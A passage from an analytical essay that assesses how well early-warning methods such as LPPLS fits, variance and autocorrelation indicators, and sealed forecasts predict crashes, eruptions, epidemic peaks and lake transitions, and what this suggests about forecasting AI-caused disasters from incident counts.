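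One kind of test used data generated from the LPPLS formula itself, with noise and a daily cycle added, so the exact date of the collapse was known. LPPLS predicted that date to within about six time steps, as early as 400 steps beforehand.

The other kind was a model of a communication network with six nodes and a slowly rising load. When a node has too much work, it fails and its work spills over to its neighbours, which may then fail too. This resembles the cascades among AI agents discussed earlier. The researchers put no oscillations into this model, so any that appeared would have to come from the failures themselves.

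The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. LPPLS scored 0.999 on data from its own formula, but it also scored 1.000 on a pure power law and 0.996 on an S-shaped curve that levels off, neither of which oscillates. In a smooth rising series, nearly all the variation is the rise itself, and the power-law part of the formula can capture most of that. The oscillating part can then stretch until one cycle or less spans the whole series, adding a bend that corrects the remaining mismatch. R² is then as high as it would be for real oscillations.

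Jeevanige and colleagues therefore propose to trust a fit only if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| At least three full oscillations before the predicted collapse | a single bend that passes for an oscillation |
| No more than a 1-in-1,000 chance that noise would look as regular | random wobbles |
| The oscillations explain at least 10% of the variation that the power law leaves over | oscillations too faint to matter |
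| An F-statistic of at least 10, comparing the fit with and without oscillations | a better fit that comes only from having more parameters |

The number of oscillations in the data is

N = (ω/2π) × ln(time left at the start ÷ time left at the end)

With ω equal to 7 and data running from 400 steps to 10 steps before the predicted collapse, N is about four. Counting oscillations is not enough, because the fitting procedure found three or more in 85% of pure power laws and in 60% of series of pure noise. Together, the four conditions rejected all 200 series without oscillations and accepted every series generated from the full formula.

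This safeguard uses up lead time. If each oscillation takes half of the remaining time, an analyst who began watching 24 months before a disaster would have only three months left after the third oscillation.

The researchers then tried several warning methods on 12 new runs of the network model, all of which ended in collapse.

| Method | Collapses it warned of | Average lead time, in steps |
|---|---|---|
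| LPPLS | 0 of 12 | none |
| Simple alarm threshold | 0 of 12 | none |
| Critical slowing down | 3 of 12 | 41 |
| Trained classifier | 12 of 12 | 334 |

LPPLS failed because the network's collapse had no accelerating oscillations to detect, which an operator could have predicted by checking the four conditions. The result matters for AI because a cascade of overloads is one of the more plausible ways for a group of AI agents to fail.

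There are two reasons to be cautious about the classifier's perfect score. First, it learned from other simulated runs in which the researchers had labelled the collapses, and AI-caused disasters supply hardly any such examples. Second, although none of the methods raised a false alarm, the researchers checked for false alarms only in the stable period before the load began to rise. A classifier that had merely learned to recognise a rising load would have scored just as well, and it would be of little use to an operator whose load rises every month without trouble.

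### Counting cases when many go unreported

The simulations closest to AI incident counts concern infectious disease, where health agencies also see only reported cases, usually as weekly or monthly totals. *Anticipating epidemic transitions with imperfect data* (Brett, O'Dea and colleagues, 2018) simulated 20 years of a disease in a population of about a million. In some runs, the average number of people that each case infects rose slowly from zero to one, the point at which a disease can sustain itself. (This number corresponds to n, the number of further failures that each failure triggers, in the earlier example of AI agents.) In the other runs, the average stayed at zero, and every case came from outside the population.

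The researchers then hid some cases, keeping as few as one in 256, and grouped the rest by week or month. They tested whether ten indicators could still distinguish runs in which the disease was emerging from runs in which it was not, using 1,000 runs of each type for every combination of settings. Seven of the indicators, including the mean, variance and autocorrelation, worked in most realistic conditions. The mean and variance still distinguished the two types almost perfectly when very few cases were left in the data.

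Erratic reporting hurt the indicators' performance far more than low reporting did. If ten cases occur each week and agencies hear of one in ten on average, the most erratic reporting in the study leaves about 95% of weeks with no reported cases and the rest with about 22 each. All ten indicators did poorly on monthly totals of such reports. Reports of AI incidents might be similarly erratic if journalists respond to one dramatic case by looking for others like it.

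Southall, Tildesley and Dyson (2020), in *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data*, explain why the variance of case counts works so well as a warning sign. If new cases arrive independently at a given rate, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The variance therefore rises before a disease takes off simply because there are more cases. It falls before a disease dies out, although critical slowing down should make it rise. In their simulations, the variance in the number of people infected at any one time rose in both situations, as the theory predicts, but the variance in the number of new cases followed the mean.

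The two studies agree on the variance but differ on some other points. Southall and colleagues assumed that agencies hear of every case, which may explain some of the differences.

| Indicator, applied to counts of new cases | Brett and colleagues, imperfect reporting | Southall and colleagues, perfect reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | works unless reporting is very erratic | not among the five they compared |
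| Variance | works unless reporting is very erratic | works, but follows the mean |
| Autocorrelation | works if reporting is not too erratic and each total covers at least as long as a person stays infectious | weak |
| Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) | unreliable | works |
| Skewness (how lopsided the counts are) | unreliable | weak |
| Kurtosis (how common extreme counts are) | unreliable | weak |

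Southall and colleagues also discuss work by O'Dea and Drake, who rejected the mean and variance because both are sensitive to reporting errors. That objection seems decisive for AI incidents. Brett and colleagues kept the share of cases reported to agencies constant within each run, apart from random variation. But a new reporting law could raise the share of AI incidents that are reported, which would also raise the mean and variance.

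A trend can also look like a warning sign even when the data are complete. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated 12 simple patterns of growth and decline without tipping points, each with two kinds of noise. In 11 of the 24 cases, including one of exponential growth, the standard deviation and the autocorrelation both rose, as they are expected to before a collapse. The trend alone is enough to cause this. As a curve steepens, the values in any stretch of fixed length lie further apart, which raises the standard deviation, and neighbouring values become more alike relative to that spread, which raises the autocorrelation.

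Jäger and Füllsack eliminated all 11 false alarms by subtracting the trend first. This would not be enough for incident counts. The AI Incident Database's annual totals of 233 and 362 average about 19 and 30 incidents a month. If the incidents were independent, the variance of the monthly count would also rise from about 19 to about 30, even after the trend was subtracted. Subtracting the trend would also remove the mean, one of the best indicators that Brett and colleagues found.

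As a partial solution, Southall and colleagues suggest smoothing the counts into an estimate of the underlying rate and studying how that rate varies. In their simulations, the variance of the smoothed rate increased before a disease spread widely and before one died out. But it gave a misleading picture of the early stages when conditions changed quickly, as they usually do in AI.

### What repetition makes possible

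Repeating an experiment lets researchers measure how often a method is wrong. Clements and Ozgul could estimate a false-alarm rate because they had healthy populations to compare with the dying ones. Verano-Espitia and colleagues could interpret the first few cracks in a sheet because other sheets had already torn. There is no control for the world's use of AI, and there have been few or no AI disasters from which to learn what the early stages look like.

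Even a well-measured error rate can be misleading outside the laboratory, because experimenters make collapse common. In the predator experiment, 26 of 37 populations died out. If a method caught 65% of collapses and gave a false alarm in 10% of the other cases, about 94% of its warnings in that experiment would be right. If the same method were used to watch for a disaster with a 1% chance of happening in any year, over 1,000 years it would catch six or seven of the ten expected disasters and raise about 99 false alarms, so only about 6% of its warnings would be right.

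Some parts of the AI problem can be repeated, though. A developer could run several hundred copies of a group of agents in an isolated environment, push half of them towards a cascading failure and leave the others alone. Rising load would have to be as common among the copies that survive as among those that fail, or the experiment would have the same flaw as the classifier test. Done properly, it would give a reliable count of hits and false alarms for that group of agents under those conditions. It would be much less informative about misuse, where an attacker chooses the moment, or about a slow loss of human oversight across an economy, which nobody can repeat.

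## Records of past disasters examined in hindsight

Researchers can't rerun a stock market crash or a volcanic eruption, so they study records of past ones. These records come from full-sized events and include the noise a real warning system would have to handle. But researchers usually study them because something went wrong, so false alarms tend to be missing.

### Market crashes as outliers

In *Large Stock Market Price Drawdowns Are Outliers*, Johansen and Sornette examined drawdowns in 12 stock indices, three exchange rates, gold and the shares of 29 large American companies. A drawdown is the total loss over an unbroken run of days on which the closing price falls, so even a tiny rise ends it. About 98% of the drawdowns fitted an exponential distribution or one with a slightly fatter tail; Sornette later put the share at 99%. The largest drawdowns, from a few to a few dozen in each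 market, were more common than that distribution predicts. Among the indices, currencies and gold, only the French CAC 40 had no clear outliers.

Drawdowns, which add up losses over successive days, can show a link between those losses that isn't visible when each day is examined separately. The Nasdaq index falls by 10% in a day about once every four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If each day's price change were independent of the last, three such days in a row would occur once in a billion trading days, or about four million years. Yet the Dow Jones index lost 30.7% in four trading days in October 1987, and other markets have fallen as much. Each day's losses during a crash must therefore make further losses more likely.

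*Stock market crashes are outliers* identifies the three largest Dow Jones crashes of the twentieth century as outliers. Two of them, in 1929 and 1987, ended long booms, but the third came with the outbreak of the First World War. News of a war can set off several days of selling, so a crash can be an outlier in size, or "dragon-king", without any build-up in prices. The size of a crash is evidence about what happens during it, which may be quite different from what happens before it.

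Sornette reports that two-thirds of the outliers were stock market crashes that followed large bubbles. A more detailed count in Johansen and Sornette's *Endogenous versus Exogenous Crashes in Financial Markets* gives bubbles a smaller share. Of 49 outliers across all markets, they attributed 25 to bubbles, 22 to outside shocks and two to Japan's long market decline. For stock indices alone, bubbles accounted for 19 of 31.

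Johansen and Sornette's classification is partly circular, because they counted a crash as the end of a bubble if prices had followed the LPPLS pattern of accelerating growth and oscillations beforehand. They also looked for major news in every case, and generally found it only where the pattern was missing, as with the German invasion of France in 1940. This gives their classification some support, although it is easier to decide which news was important after the market has fallen. They chose the crashes by a fixed rule, in response to critics who suspected them of picking convenient examples. But because they started from crashes, their search can't show how often the pattern appears without a crash following.

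### How stable the fits are

If one mechanism drives all bubbles, the fitted curves should resemble one another. Across more than thirty crashes, Johansen and Sornette found that ω, which sets the spacing of the oscillations, was about 6.4 ± 1.6, and that the exponent that sets how sharply the curve bends was about 0.33 ± 0.18.

*Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2013) checks these ranges against Hong Kong's Hang Seng index from 1970 to 2008. It counts a crash whenever the index reaches its highest level in a year and then loses at least a quarter of its value within 60 weekdays. The best-fitting curve fell within the ranges for seven of the 11 crashes. However, Johansen and Sornette had already studied eight of the 11. The curve fell within the ranges for six of those eight, but for only one of the other three, the crash of 2007. The fit for that crash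 gave the right day, but it used prices right up to the peak.

The same paper found that Johansen and Sornette had moved the start of the bubble in four of their eight Hang Seng cases, once by more than three years. Some of these changes were reasonable, since a long flat period is hardly part of a bubble, but others had no obvious justification. The theory holds that investors stay in a bubble only if they expect prices to keep rising, as compensation for the growing risk of a crash, but the fitted curve fell at some point in 18 of 30 published cases.

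Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, explain why the results are so unstable. They call LPPLS a sloppy function because some of its parameters can change a great deal while the curve fits the data almost equally well. The crash date is one of the parameters that can change most. Leaving out a few prices, or sometimes just one, can therefore change whether an analyst diagnoses a bubble.

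To measure the uncertainty, they generated 1,000 artificial price series from the formula, with noise like that in the Hang Seng index before its 1987 crash. The average estimate of the crash date became accurate about 60 trading days before the crash. But a real market has only one price series, and the standard deviation of an estimate from one series was about half the time remaining. With 60 trading days to go, the 95% range for the crash date would cover the next 120 trading days, or five to six months. Estimates from real prices would probably be less accurate, because real prices may not follow the formula.

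Brée and colleagues also re-examined a claim that the model gives few false alarms. The claim rested on five bubbles that the model had identified in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008, all of which supposedly came before well-known crashes. Brée and colleagues defined a crash as a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks and counted 12 crashes, only two of which matched the five bubbles. By that definition, the model gave three false alarms and missed ten crashes, though a different definition would give different numbers.

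### Counting the time spent on alert

The most favourable results come from Yan, Woodard and Sornette (2010), in *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets*. They inverted the LPPLS formula to look for accelerating falls in the S&P 500, and tried to predict the rebounds that follow. They fitted the formula to 11,662 overlapping stretches of prices from 1950 to 2009. They used the fits from before 1975 to work out which features tended to come before a rebound, then applied what they found to the later years.

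Yan and colleagues judged the results with an error diagram, which plots the share of events that a method misses against the share of time it spends on alert. An alarm that comes on at random for 20% of the time should catch about 20% of the events. Their alarm did much better than that for the years after 1975. This test is far more informative than a collection of good fits, because every quiet day spent on alert counts against the method.

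The result still calls for caution, partly because predicting a rebound is different from predicting a crash. Yan and colleagues define a rebound as a day with the lowest price of the 200 days on either side. The market can reach such a low only after a fall, so an alarm that came on during every long decline would also beat a random one. The result would be more convincing if LPPLS beat a simple rule like that. The researchers also designed the test in 2010, already knowing what the market had done since 1975.

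Yan and colleagues also mention a preliminary estimate that about a third of bubbles deflate without a crash. If so, even a method that identified every bubble correctly would be wrong about a third of the time when it predicted a crash.

### Acceleration before eruptions

Small earthquakes often become more frequent before a volcano erupts. Under Voight's relation, their rate can follow a power law of the time left, which gives a date for the eruption, or it can grow exponentially, which gives no date. To predict a date from exponential growth, a forecaster would need to know in advance what rate of earthquakes the volcano can withstand.

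Bell, Greenhough and colleagues (2011), in *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes*, compared the two curves on five volcanic sequences and one laboratory test. An earlier study had favoured exponential growth for two of the sequences, but it fitted curves to the running total of earthquakes. This is a poor method because a running total can only rise and each value includes all the earlier ones. Bell and colleagues instead fitted the curves to the times of individual earthquakes and allowed for random variation in their number.

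| Sequence | Better fit |
|---|---|
| Kilauea, before the 1983 eruption | neither |
| Mauna Loa, before the 1984 eruption | exponential |
| Kilauea, before magma forced its way into the rock in August 1981 | exponential |
| Kilauea, before the same thing happened in June 1982 | exponential |
| Etna, before the September 1989 eruption | power law |
| Sandstone under constant load | power law |

The three exponential results don't rule out a power law. The two curves differ mainly at the very end, and a volcano may erupt before then if magma escapes early. Bell and colleagues generated an artificial power-law sequence, cut off its last 20 days and treated the cut as the eruption. An exponential curve fitted the remaining data slightly better than a power law did. A forecaster might therefore not know whether the trend implied an eruption date until it was almost too late to use that date.

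Small samples make the choice even harder. With complete sequences and a known failure time, the method picked the right curve in 99% of simulations with 1,000 events, 90% with 100 and 70% with 20, compared with 50% for guessing. Twenty serious AI incidents would therefore be weak evidence of which curve they followed, even after the disaster.

The build-up to Kilauea's 1983 eruption lasted more than five years and included many smaller eruptions and intrusions of magma, often preceded by shorter accelerations of their own. Someone watching in 1981 could not have told from the rising rate alone whether a small event or a large one was coming.

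These sequences can't provide a false-alarm rate, because all of them ended in an eruption, an intrusion or a broken rock. The signs can still be useful, though. *Extreme events and predictability of catastrophic failure in composite materials* (2012), a review from the University of Edinburgh, notes that people have successfully evacuated before several eruptions.

### Characteristic earthquakes

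Researchers still disagree about whether any large earthquakes are dragon-kings. Across a region such as California, earthquake energies follow a power law, and earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Some seismologists believe that individual faults rupture along most of their length, in "characteristic earthquakes", more often than their smaller earthquakes would suggest. Sornette cites counts from narrow strips around the San Andreas fault and two other Californian faults, where the largest earthquakes are more common than the power law predicts.

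Critics reply that drawing the strips creates the excess, which disappears when the strips are merged back into the wider region. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a region has had 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 5, 100 of magnitude 6 and 10 of magnitude 7, as the power law predicts. Magnitude 7 earthquakes need a long fault, and each of the region's ten long faults has had one. Smaller earthquakes can happen anywhere, and 80% of them occur away from the long faults.

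| Area | Magnitude 5 | Magnitude 6 | Magnitude 7 | Magnitude 7 predicted from the smaller ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Strip around one long fault | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

In each strip, the largest earthquake looks five times too common, although nothing unusual has happened in the region as a whole. The count for the strip is accurate and matters to people who live beside the fault, but it isn't evidence that a special mechanism produces the largest earthquakes.

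To settle the matter, Sornette suggests identifying regions where faults are strongly coupled and similar to one another, which is where theory predicts dragon-kings. Researchers would do this without looking at the regions' earthquake records, and only then check for an excess. Nobody had done this when Sornette wrote in 2009. The Edinburgh review leans towards the critics, suggesting that extreme earthquakes may strike without obvious warning because they are "not statistically special". It adds that forecasts based on how earthquakes cluster can still have significant skill, but they give the chance of an earthquake above a certain size and do not predict a particular one.

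The choice of category matters just as much for AI. The Minab strike might look like an extreme outlier among all AI incidents but fairly ordinary among air strikes that used AI-assisted targeting. An analyst who chose the category after the strike could reach either conclusion.

### Lakes that changed and lakes that did not

Ecologists have tested the signs of critical slowing down, such as rising variance, on real lakes. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used long records of plankton from nine lakes. They first looked for critical transitions, sudden shifts from one stable state to another as conditions gradually change. Many of the lakes had changed abruptly, but only four seemed to have gone through a critical transition. In each of those four, the transition affected only the plant plankton or only the animal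 plankton. This gave 44 data series that were heading for a transition and 242 that were not.

The researchers then tested how often different methods could tell the two groups of lakes apart. The best method combined data on several kinds of plankton and was right 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data. The 95% range for the yearly figure was 47% to 87%, so even that result may have been no better than a coin toss. One common method, which tracks a single series through a moving window, was right only 29% of the time on yearly data. The tests also favored the methods, because the researchers had cleaned the data in the way that gave the most correct predictions for the lakes that did change.

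EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained to recognise tipping points, illustrates why the stable cases matter. One version correctly classified 88% of the yearly series that were heading for a transition but only 6% of the stable ones, so a study of the first group alone would have made it look excellent. At those rates, it would give about 39 correct warnings for the 44 changing series and about 227 false alarms for the 242 stable ones. Roughly 15% of its warnings would be right, about the same as the share of all the series that were heading for a transition, so a lake manager would learn almost nothing from a warning. Another version, trained on rescaled data, correctly classified 97% of the stable series but only 8% of the others.

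Part of the trouble may be that critical slowing down applies to fewer lakes than ecologists had assumed. O'Brien and colleagues argue that many abrupt changes have other causes, such as a sudden change in the lake's surroundings. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) still calls testing the signals on future events a critical challenge.

### COVID-19 in England

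The results for epidemics look much better. Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025), in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, studied daily case counts from 315 local areas of England between June 2020 and December 2021. They subtracted the regional average from each area's case rate and measured the variance of the remainder over the previous seven days. They counted a warning when this variance was more than two standard deviations from its long-run average for at least three days in a row. More than 86% of the areas gave a warning before cases peaked around Christmas 2020, and the other 44 did not.

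But the event was the peak of a wave, when each infected person begins to infect fewer than one other on average. Every wave has a peak, so an alarm triggered by any rapid rise in cases would nearly always be followed by one. Random variation in case counts is also larger when there are more cases, so some of the warnings may have reflected only a large increase in an area's cases. Looker and colleagues accepted any warning from the end of October onwards, or from the area's previous turning point if that was later, and give no false-alarm rate.

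The method was worse at warning that a wave was about to begin, which would be more useful to a health service. In simulations where people gradually came into closer contact, only 15% of runs produced a warning before the disease could sustain itself. Most warnings came later, while cases were climbing towards the peak. In the real data, the method apparently gave no warning in any area before the turning point of March 2021. Looker and colleagues acknowledge that a warning doesn't show which kind of change is coming, or when.

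Comparing places gave more reliable warnings than watching one place. When the researchers measured how much the areas within each of seven health regions differed from one another, they got a warning before all three main peaks in every region. The earliest local warnings before Christmas came mostly from the east and south-east, where the more infectious Alpha variant probably began to spread. The equivalent for AI might be to compare incident rates across hospitals or companies that use the same model, since a new fault could show up in a few of them first.

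### The prosecutor's fallacy

In 1968, California's Supreme Court overturned a conviction that was based on a probability calculation. A mathematics instructor had testified that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The prosecution wrongly treated this as the chance that the defendant was innocent. If one person in a million matches a description, about five people in a city of five million will match, and at least four of them are innocent.

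Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, argue that hindsight studies of collapses make it easy to confuse two probabilities. These studies estimate the share of collapses that were preceded by a signal, but a forecaster needs to know the share of signals that are followed by a collapse. The first can be high while the second is very low.

They also simulated populations in which births and deaths occurred at random. Each population tended to return to its usual size after a disturbance, but usually died out if it fell below a certain threshold. The researchers kept all conditions constant, so no population was approaching a tipping point and there was nothing for a warning signal to detect. Even so, 266 populations fell below the threshold by chance and collapsed.

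Boettiger and Hastings measured the variance and autocorrelation of each of these populations in a moving window, using its record up to just before it crossed the threshold. In many of the 266, both rose much more strongly than in identical populations that had survived. An ecologist with only those records would probably have concluded that the populations were losing stability.

The reason is clearer with invented numbers. Suppose that a population is usually about 500 and that the threshold for collapse is 200. In normal times, five successive readings might be 510, 490, 505, 495 and 500, with a standard deviation of about 7. A population that is about to collapse by chance has to fall from 500 to 200 quickly, because something keeps pulling it back towards 500. Its last five readings might be 480, 430, 370, 300 and 230, which raises the standard deviation to about 89 and so greatly increases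 the variance. The autocorrelation rises as well, because each reading is closer to the one before it than to the population's usual size.

Each record stops just before the collapse, so the population's slide from 500 to 300 always comes at the end, where it looks like a growing warning signal. Other populations also slide from 500 to 300 but then recover. The variance in their records rises and then falls again, but a study of collapses never includes those records.

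The collapse of all 266 populations does not show that the signal worked, because at the moment of the warning, a population at 300 was still more likely to recover than to collapse. If, say, one slide in 50 ended in collapse, a forecaster who warned every time would be wrong 49 times out of 50.

Cutting the slide out of the record isn't a good solution, because nobody knows exactly where it begins in real data, and the same cut could remove the real signal from a system that is approaching a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings did better by fitting a model of a population approaching a tipping point, which gave no false sign of one in any of the 266 records, but they warn that this method may also be affected by the problem. They consider repeated experiments the only real remedy, because those keep every case, whatever its outcome.

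The fallacy affects the records in this section to very different degrees, depending on whether they include cases that did not end in disaster.

| Records | Cases that did not end in disaster | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Market crashes, Johansen and Sornette | none, because the search begins with the largest falls | not possible |
| Market rebounds, Yan and colleagues | all trading days, including quiet ones | possible, but for rebounds and not crashes |
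| Volcanoes and rock, Bell and colleagues | none | not possible |
| Characteristic earthquakes | many small earthquakes, but the dispute is about sizes and not warning signs | does not apply |
| Lakes, O'Brien and colleagues | 242 stable series | measured, and high for some methods |
| COVID-19, Looker and colleagues | quiet periods between waves, but no count of the warnings in them | not given |

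An inquiry into an AI-caused disaster would have the same gap if it used only the logs of the system that failed. Investigators would also need logs from similar systems that never caused a disaster, including any in which errors rose just as fast and then fell.

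## Forecasts made before the event

When a forecaster commits to predictions before the event, the false alarms stay on the record along with the successes. Sornette has helped run two experiments of this kind, one on financial bubbles and one, still under way, on a volcano.

### How a sealed forecast works

The forecaster writes a prediction in a file and runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the string. The forecaster posts the string on an independent archive, which records the date, and keeps the file private. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster releases the file, and anyone can hash it again and check that the strings match.

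In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) kept their warnings secret to avoid problems of liability, ethics and speculation. Secrecy also prevents people from acting on a warning and affecting the test's result.

A matching hash proves only that the file existed, unaltered, by the date on the archive. A dishonest forecaster could still publish hashes of ten contradictory files and reveal only the one that came true. To rule this out, both experiments publish a running list of hashes and promise to reveal every file. However, neither experiment defined what counts as a success, and a hash cannot be used to determine this.

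### The Financial Bubble Experiment

The experiment began on November 2, 2009, at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. It tested whether anyone can identify a bubble before it ends, and whether anyone can predict the end date better than chance. Each week the team fitted the LPPLS formula to thousands of price series and picked the strongest matches. For most of the bubbles, the team gave two date ranges for the end, a narrow one with a stated probability of 60% and a wide one with 90%.

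| Forecasts sealed | Bubbles named | Bubbles with an end window | Files opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November and December 2009 | 4 | 4 | May 3, 2010 |
| May 2010 | 7 | 4 | November 1, 2010 |
| November 2010 | 27 | 25 | May 2, 2011 |

That makes 38 bubbles, although some assets came up more than once (cotton was in all three rounds). The team admitted at the start that it would have liked to define success precisely but left this for later. After opening the 2009 files, it looked at the largest fall in each price, the share of days on which the price rose, and the smoothed growth rate.

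| Asset, 2009 round | What happened | The team's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | growth stopped within the window; the largest fall, 11%, came about two weeks after it | success |
| Gold | fell 13% within the window, then levelled off | success |
| Cotton | fell 12% within the window, then recovered | partial success or failure |
| European corporate bonds | growth slowed from 20% to 9.1% a year, one or two months before the forecast | a real bubble, but already over |

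If the team had promised in advance to count only falls of at least 10% that began inside the wide window, two of the four forecasts would still have succeeded, but one would have been cotton instead of Brazil. The wide window for gold was nearly 11 months long, which made that forecast easy to fulfil.

Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, gave each forecast in the November 2010 round a "somewhat subjective" score of −1, 0 or 1. They gave 24 of the 27 forecast bubbles the top score for having been bubbles. At least 15 of the 25 windows forecast for a bubble's end got the top score, and at least three got the lowest.

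The dates weaken this result. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of November 10, the last day of data, so the forecasts were closer to one test than to 25. By that day, 23 of the 25 wide windows had already opened. A forecaster who predicted that every rise was ending around then might have done about as well. The team posted the hash on November 12, so some of the falls may have begun before the forecasts were sealed.

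The May 2010 round had a similar weakness. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) dated those forecasts May 12 in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* but uploaded the hash to the archive on May 31, when all four wide windows had already opened.

Sornette and colleagues also limited the experiment to moderate bubbles and counted a plateau as an ending. They reasoned that bubbles large enough to end in a devastating crash come once or twice a decade at most, so a test on those alone would take too long "in relation to, say, an academic career". Even a perfect score would not have shown whether the method works for the largest crashes, which matter most here.

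### The decline that did not continue

In August 2002, two years into a long fall in US share prices, Sornette and Zhou's *The US 2000-2002 Market Descent* openly forecast the path of the S&P 500. They fitted the index with what Sornette calls an antibubble, a decline from a peak in which the oscillations slow down instead of speeding up. The pattern was statistically very strong, and the Japanese market had followed a similar path 11 years earlier. They predicted that the index would rise until about the end of 2002 or early 2003, then fall steeply until the first half of 2004. Instead, it climbed from 2003 onwards.

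*Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2009), which Sornette co-wrote, accepts that this forecast failed. The economists Lux and Rosser had concluded from the failure that Sornette's group could not forecast crashes. The paper argues that they confuse predicting the end of a bubble with extrapolating a decline. It compares the first task to estimating a date of birth from the growth of a foetus, and the second to predicting when an old person will die, which outside events can hasten or delay.

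The formulas support this distinction up to a point. The date t_c marks the end of a bubble, but in an antibubble it marks the start of the decline. Zhou and Sornette acknowledge in *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market "Antibubble"* that the antibubble formula gives no duration, and that it takes three to six months to notice that the pattern has ended. The 2002 forecast therefore also had to assume that the decline would last.

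But a bubble forecast also needs its pattern to last from the final data point until t_c. Jiang and colleagues partly blame the 2002 failure on the Federal Reserve, which cut its interest rate from 6.5% in 2000 to 1% in 2003. A central bank can just as easily cut short or prolong a bubble. Sornette and Zhou derived both patterns from the same theory of herding among investors, and described their analysis as a "(rather complex nonlinear) extrapolation of the past". So the failure counts against the assumption, shared by both kinds of forecast, that a curve which fits very well will keep fitting.

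Zhou and Sornette also found that the decline was still continuing when the index was priced in euros, pounds or gold. Jiang and colleagues rightly don't claim that this turns the failure into a success, because a fixed forecast should rule out choosing the currency after the event. *Fundamental Factors versus Herding in the 2000-2005 US Stock Market and Prediction*, also by Zhou and Sornette, fitted a more flexible formula to prices up to March 2005 and suggested that the market was "not yet ready for a solid recovery", but the index went on rising until October 2007.

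If the distinction is sound, forecasts of the ends of bubbles should be accurate when judged separately. Jiang and colleagues offer two Chinese examples. In September 2007, Zhou and Sornette predicted that a bubble in Chinese shares would end in early 2008, and Sornette announced this at a hedge fund conference on October 18. The Shanghai index had peaked two days earlier. Jiang and colleagues count the forecast as a success by citing a different index, which tracks Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong and peaked on November 2.

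The other example is much better. On July 10, 2009, the group publicly forecast that the Shanghai index would most likely turn between July 17 and 27, within a wider window that ran to August 10. The index peaked on August 4 and lost 22% that month. Sornette's reply is therefore a fair reason to score bubbles and declines separately, but some of the scoring for bubbles is generous.

### A volcano that poses no danger

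Axial Seamount is a volcano on the seafloor about 480 kilometres off Oregon. It erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. It endangers nobody, so forecasters can publish predictions about it without causing harm if they are wrong. The geophysicist William Chadwick told Jefferson Public Radio (2024) that at a dangerous volcano, people might have to evacuate because of an unreliable prediction.

Chadwick and a colleague, Scott Nooner, first used a method that didn't require a theory of acceleration. The seafloor rises as magma collects beneath it and sinks by two or three metres during an eruption. Eruptions seemed to start at about the same height each time, so they calculated when the seafloor would reach that height at its current rate of rise. *Axial Seamount* (Chadwick, Nooner and colleagues, 2021) reports that this method gave a one-year window for the 2015 eruption, seven months before it happened.

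The seafloor was then rising at a fairly steady 60 to 90 centimetres a year. After the eruption, the rate dropped from over 100 centimetres a year to almost nothing by August 2023, recovered to about 25 in 2024, and then fell again. In *Blog to chronicle eruption forecasts at Axial Seamount*, Chadwick and Nooner (2025) candidly recorded their attempts to adjust their forecasts to these changes.

| Date of forecast | Window for the next eruption | Result by November 2026 |
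|---|---|---|
| Summer 2019 | 2020 to 2022 | wrong |
| December 2019 | 2020 to 2024 | wrong |
| July 2020 | 2022 to 2025 | wrong |
| January 2021 | 2022 to 2026 | open |
| April 2021 | 2025 to 2030 | open |
| June 2024 | 2025 to 2026 | open |
| July 2024 | by the end of 2025 | wrong |
| December 2025 | by the end of 2026 | open |

An eruption in December 2026 would fall inside four of these eight windows, but the forecasters have since replaced three of those four. Chadwick and Nooner admit that they have "moved the goalposts", and that anyone who keeps doing so will eventually be right without proving much. Oregon State University's forecast page also now extends the line to a height of 30 centimetres above the 2015 level, up from 20. In Science News' *An underwater volcano off Oregon didn’t erupt in 2025 after all*, Chadwick said that, in retrospect, "we got lucky in 2015".

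The December 2025 forecast uses a different signal, the number of earthquakes per centimetre of uplift. There were about 300 earthquakes a day in late 2025, about a seventh as many as the 2,200 or so a day before the 2015 eruption. But the seafloor was also rising much more slowly, so the number per centimetre had only roughly halved. AI incident counts also need to be divided by a measure of exposure.

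Lei and Sornette began their sealed experiment at Axial on November 8, 2025, with Chadwick and Nooner among their collaborators. They fit LPPLS to the uplift and to the energy released by earthquakes, and publish the hash of a new forecast roughly once a month. The twelfth release, dated November 10, 2026, uses data up to October 28. The volcano had not erupted by then, so all 12 forecasts remain sealed.

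The seal prevents anyone from changing the forecasts unnoticed, but Lei and colleagues will work out the criteria for success only after they open the files. They may also adjust the model along the way, provided they document the changes. If the forecasts prove wrong, they will open the files at an unspecified "later date", whereas the Financial Bubble Experiment announced its opening dates in advance.

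Each fit needs at least 30 weekly data points, or 210 days, to estimate the formula's seven parameters. At its 2025 rate, the AI Incident Database would record about 210 incidents in that time, few of them serious.

### What a few hits and misses can establish

Geologists have counted at least 49 eruptions at Axial in the past 800 years, so a one-year window chosen at random would contain an eruption about 6% of the time. If a good method would be right 60% of the time, one hit multiplies the odds that the method is good, rather than no better than chance, by ten. Each miss multiplies those odds by about 0.43 (40% divided by 94%). After one hit and three misses, the odds are about 0.8 times their starting value, so we have learned almost nothing from the four forecasts about whether the method is good.

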